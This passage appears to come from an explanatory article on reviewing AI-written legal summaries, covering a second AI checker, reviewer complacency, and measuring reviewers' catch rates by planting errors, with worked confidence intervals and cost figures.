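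The models in that study answered test questions, which is a different task from comparing a summary with a file. A model that wrongly guessed the outcome of the customs case might still detect that the file doesn't mention one, particularly if asked to find support for each sentence rather than approve the summary. The checker cannot correct faults in the material itself, such as a mistranslated article, because both tools read the same text. False assurances are another risk, since Liu and Gao found that models given them missed more flaws in code.

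Reviewers may also check less carefully when they see that a second AI has approved the output. In the example above, if the two AIs' errors were independent, reviewers' own catch rate would have to fall from 70 to 25 percent before the second AI did more harm than good. But if the second AI flags only errors that reviewers would have caught anyway, even a small drop in their attention could leave the company worse off. One precaution is to show reviewers the passages the second AI flags, without marking the rest as approved.

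### Testing reviewers with planted errors

None of these designs has a known catch rate for legal work, but a department can measure its own by planting errors. Someone takes summaries a careful reader has already verified, changes or deletes a fact in each, and puts them in the normal queue. Because the department knows where the errors are, it can count how many the reviewers find. It must also prevent anyone from acting on an altered summary, for example by having the system intercept it after approval.

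Suppose the pump maker plants 20 errors and its reviewers find 12. The estimated catch rate is 12 / 20 = 60 percent. With so few errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent. If the company planted 200 errors and the reviewers found 120, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 53 to 67 percent.

The result can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain, as software engineers have done for undiscovered bugs since the 1970s. If the reviewers catch 60 percent of errors and found 15 real ones in the same batch, the batch probably contained 15 / 0.6 = 25, of which they missed 10. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number missed would range from about 4 to 27.

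Both estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. An average can also hide poor detection of one kind of error. If ten of the planted errors were false statements and ten were omissions, the 12 errors found could be nine false statements and three omissions. The department would then catch most errors like "closed without charges" but miss most omissions like the bribery trial. It should report the two figures separately, and plant more omissions before relying on either.

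Airports use the same method. Their X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has tested the accuracy of firms' sanctions screening, and a consultant on the ComplyAdvantage panel advises banks to keep a list of names that a screening tool should or should not match. Those tests measure the software. To measure its analysts' work too, a bank would have to send them the resulting alerts without warning.

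Planted errors may also improve checking by making errors less rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. The method that worked was regular short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, after which people kept searching properly when targets became rare again. A legal department could do the same with ten minutes of practice on altered summaries each week. Reviewers who expect planted errors may catch more than they normally would, which helps training but makes their usual performance harder to measure.

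The direct cost is modest. At $60 per check, reviewing 20 altered summaries costs $1,200, and preparing them might take someone a day or two. Loss of trust could be a bigger problem if staff feel that managers are trying to trap them. Telling staff in advance that the department plants errors, and showing them the ones they missed, should help. Managers should also avoid judging individuals on such small samples. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors in the long run has about a one-in-eleven chance of finding at most one of five planted errors, and a one-in-thirteen chance of finding all five.

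A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. With the figures used earlier, the second pump maker's $60 check is worth its cost if reviewers catch more than 23 percent of errors, and even the low end of the 36 to 81 percent interval is above that. At the first company, where an error costs less, reviewers have to catch 75 percent, and 20 planted errors are too few to tell whether they do.
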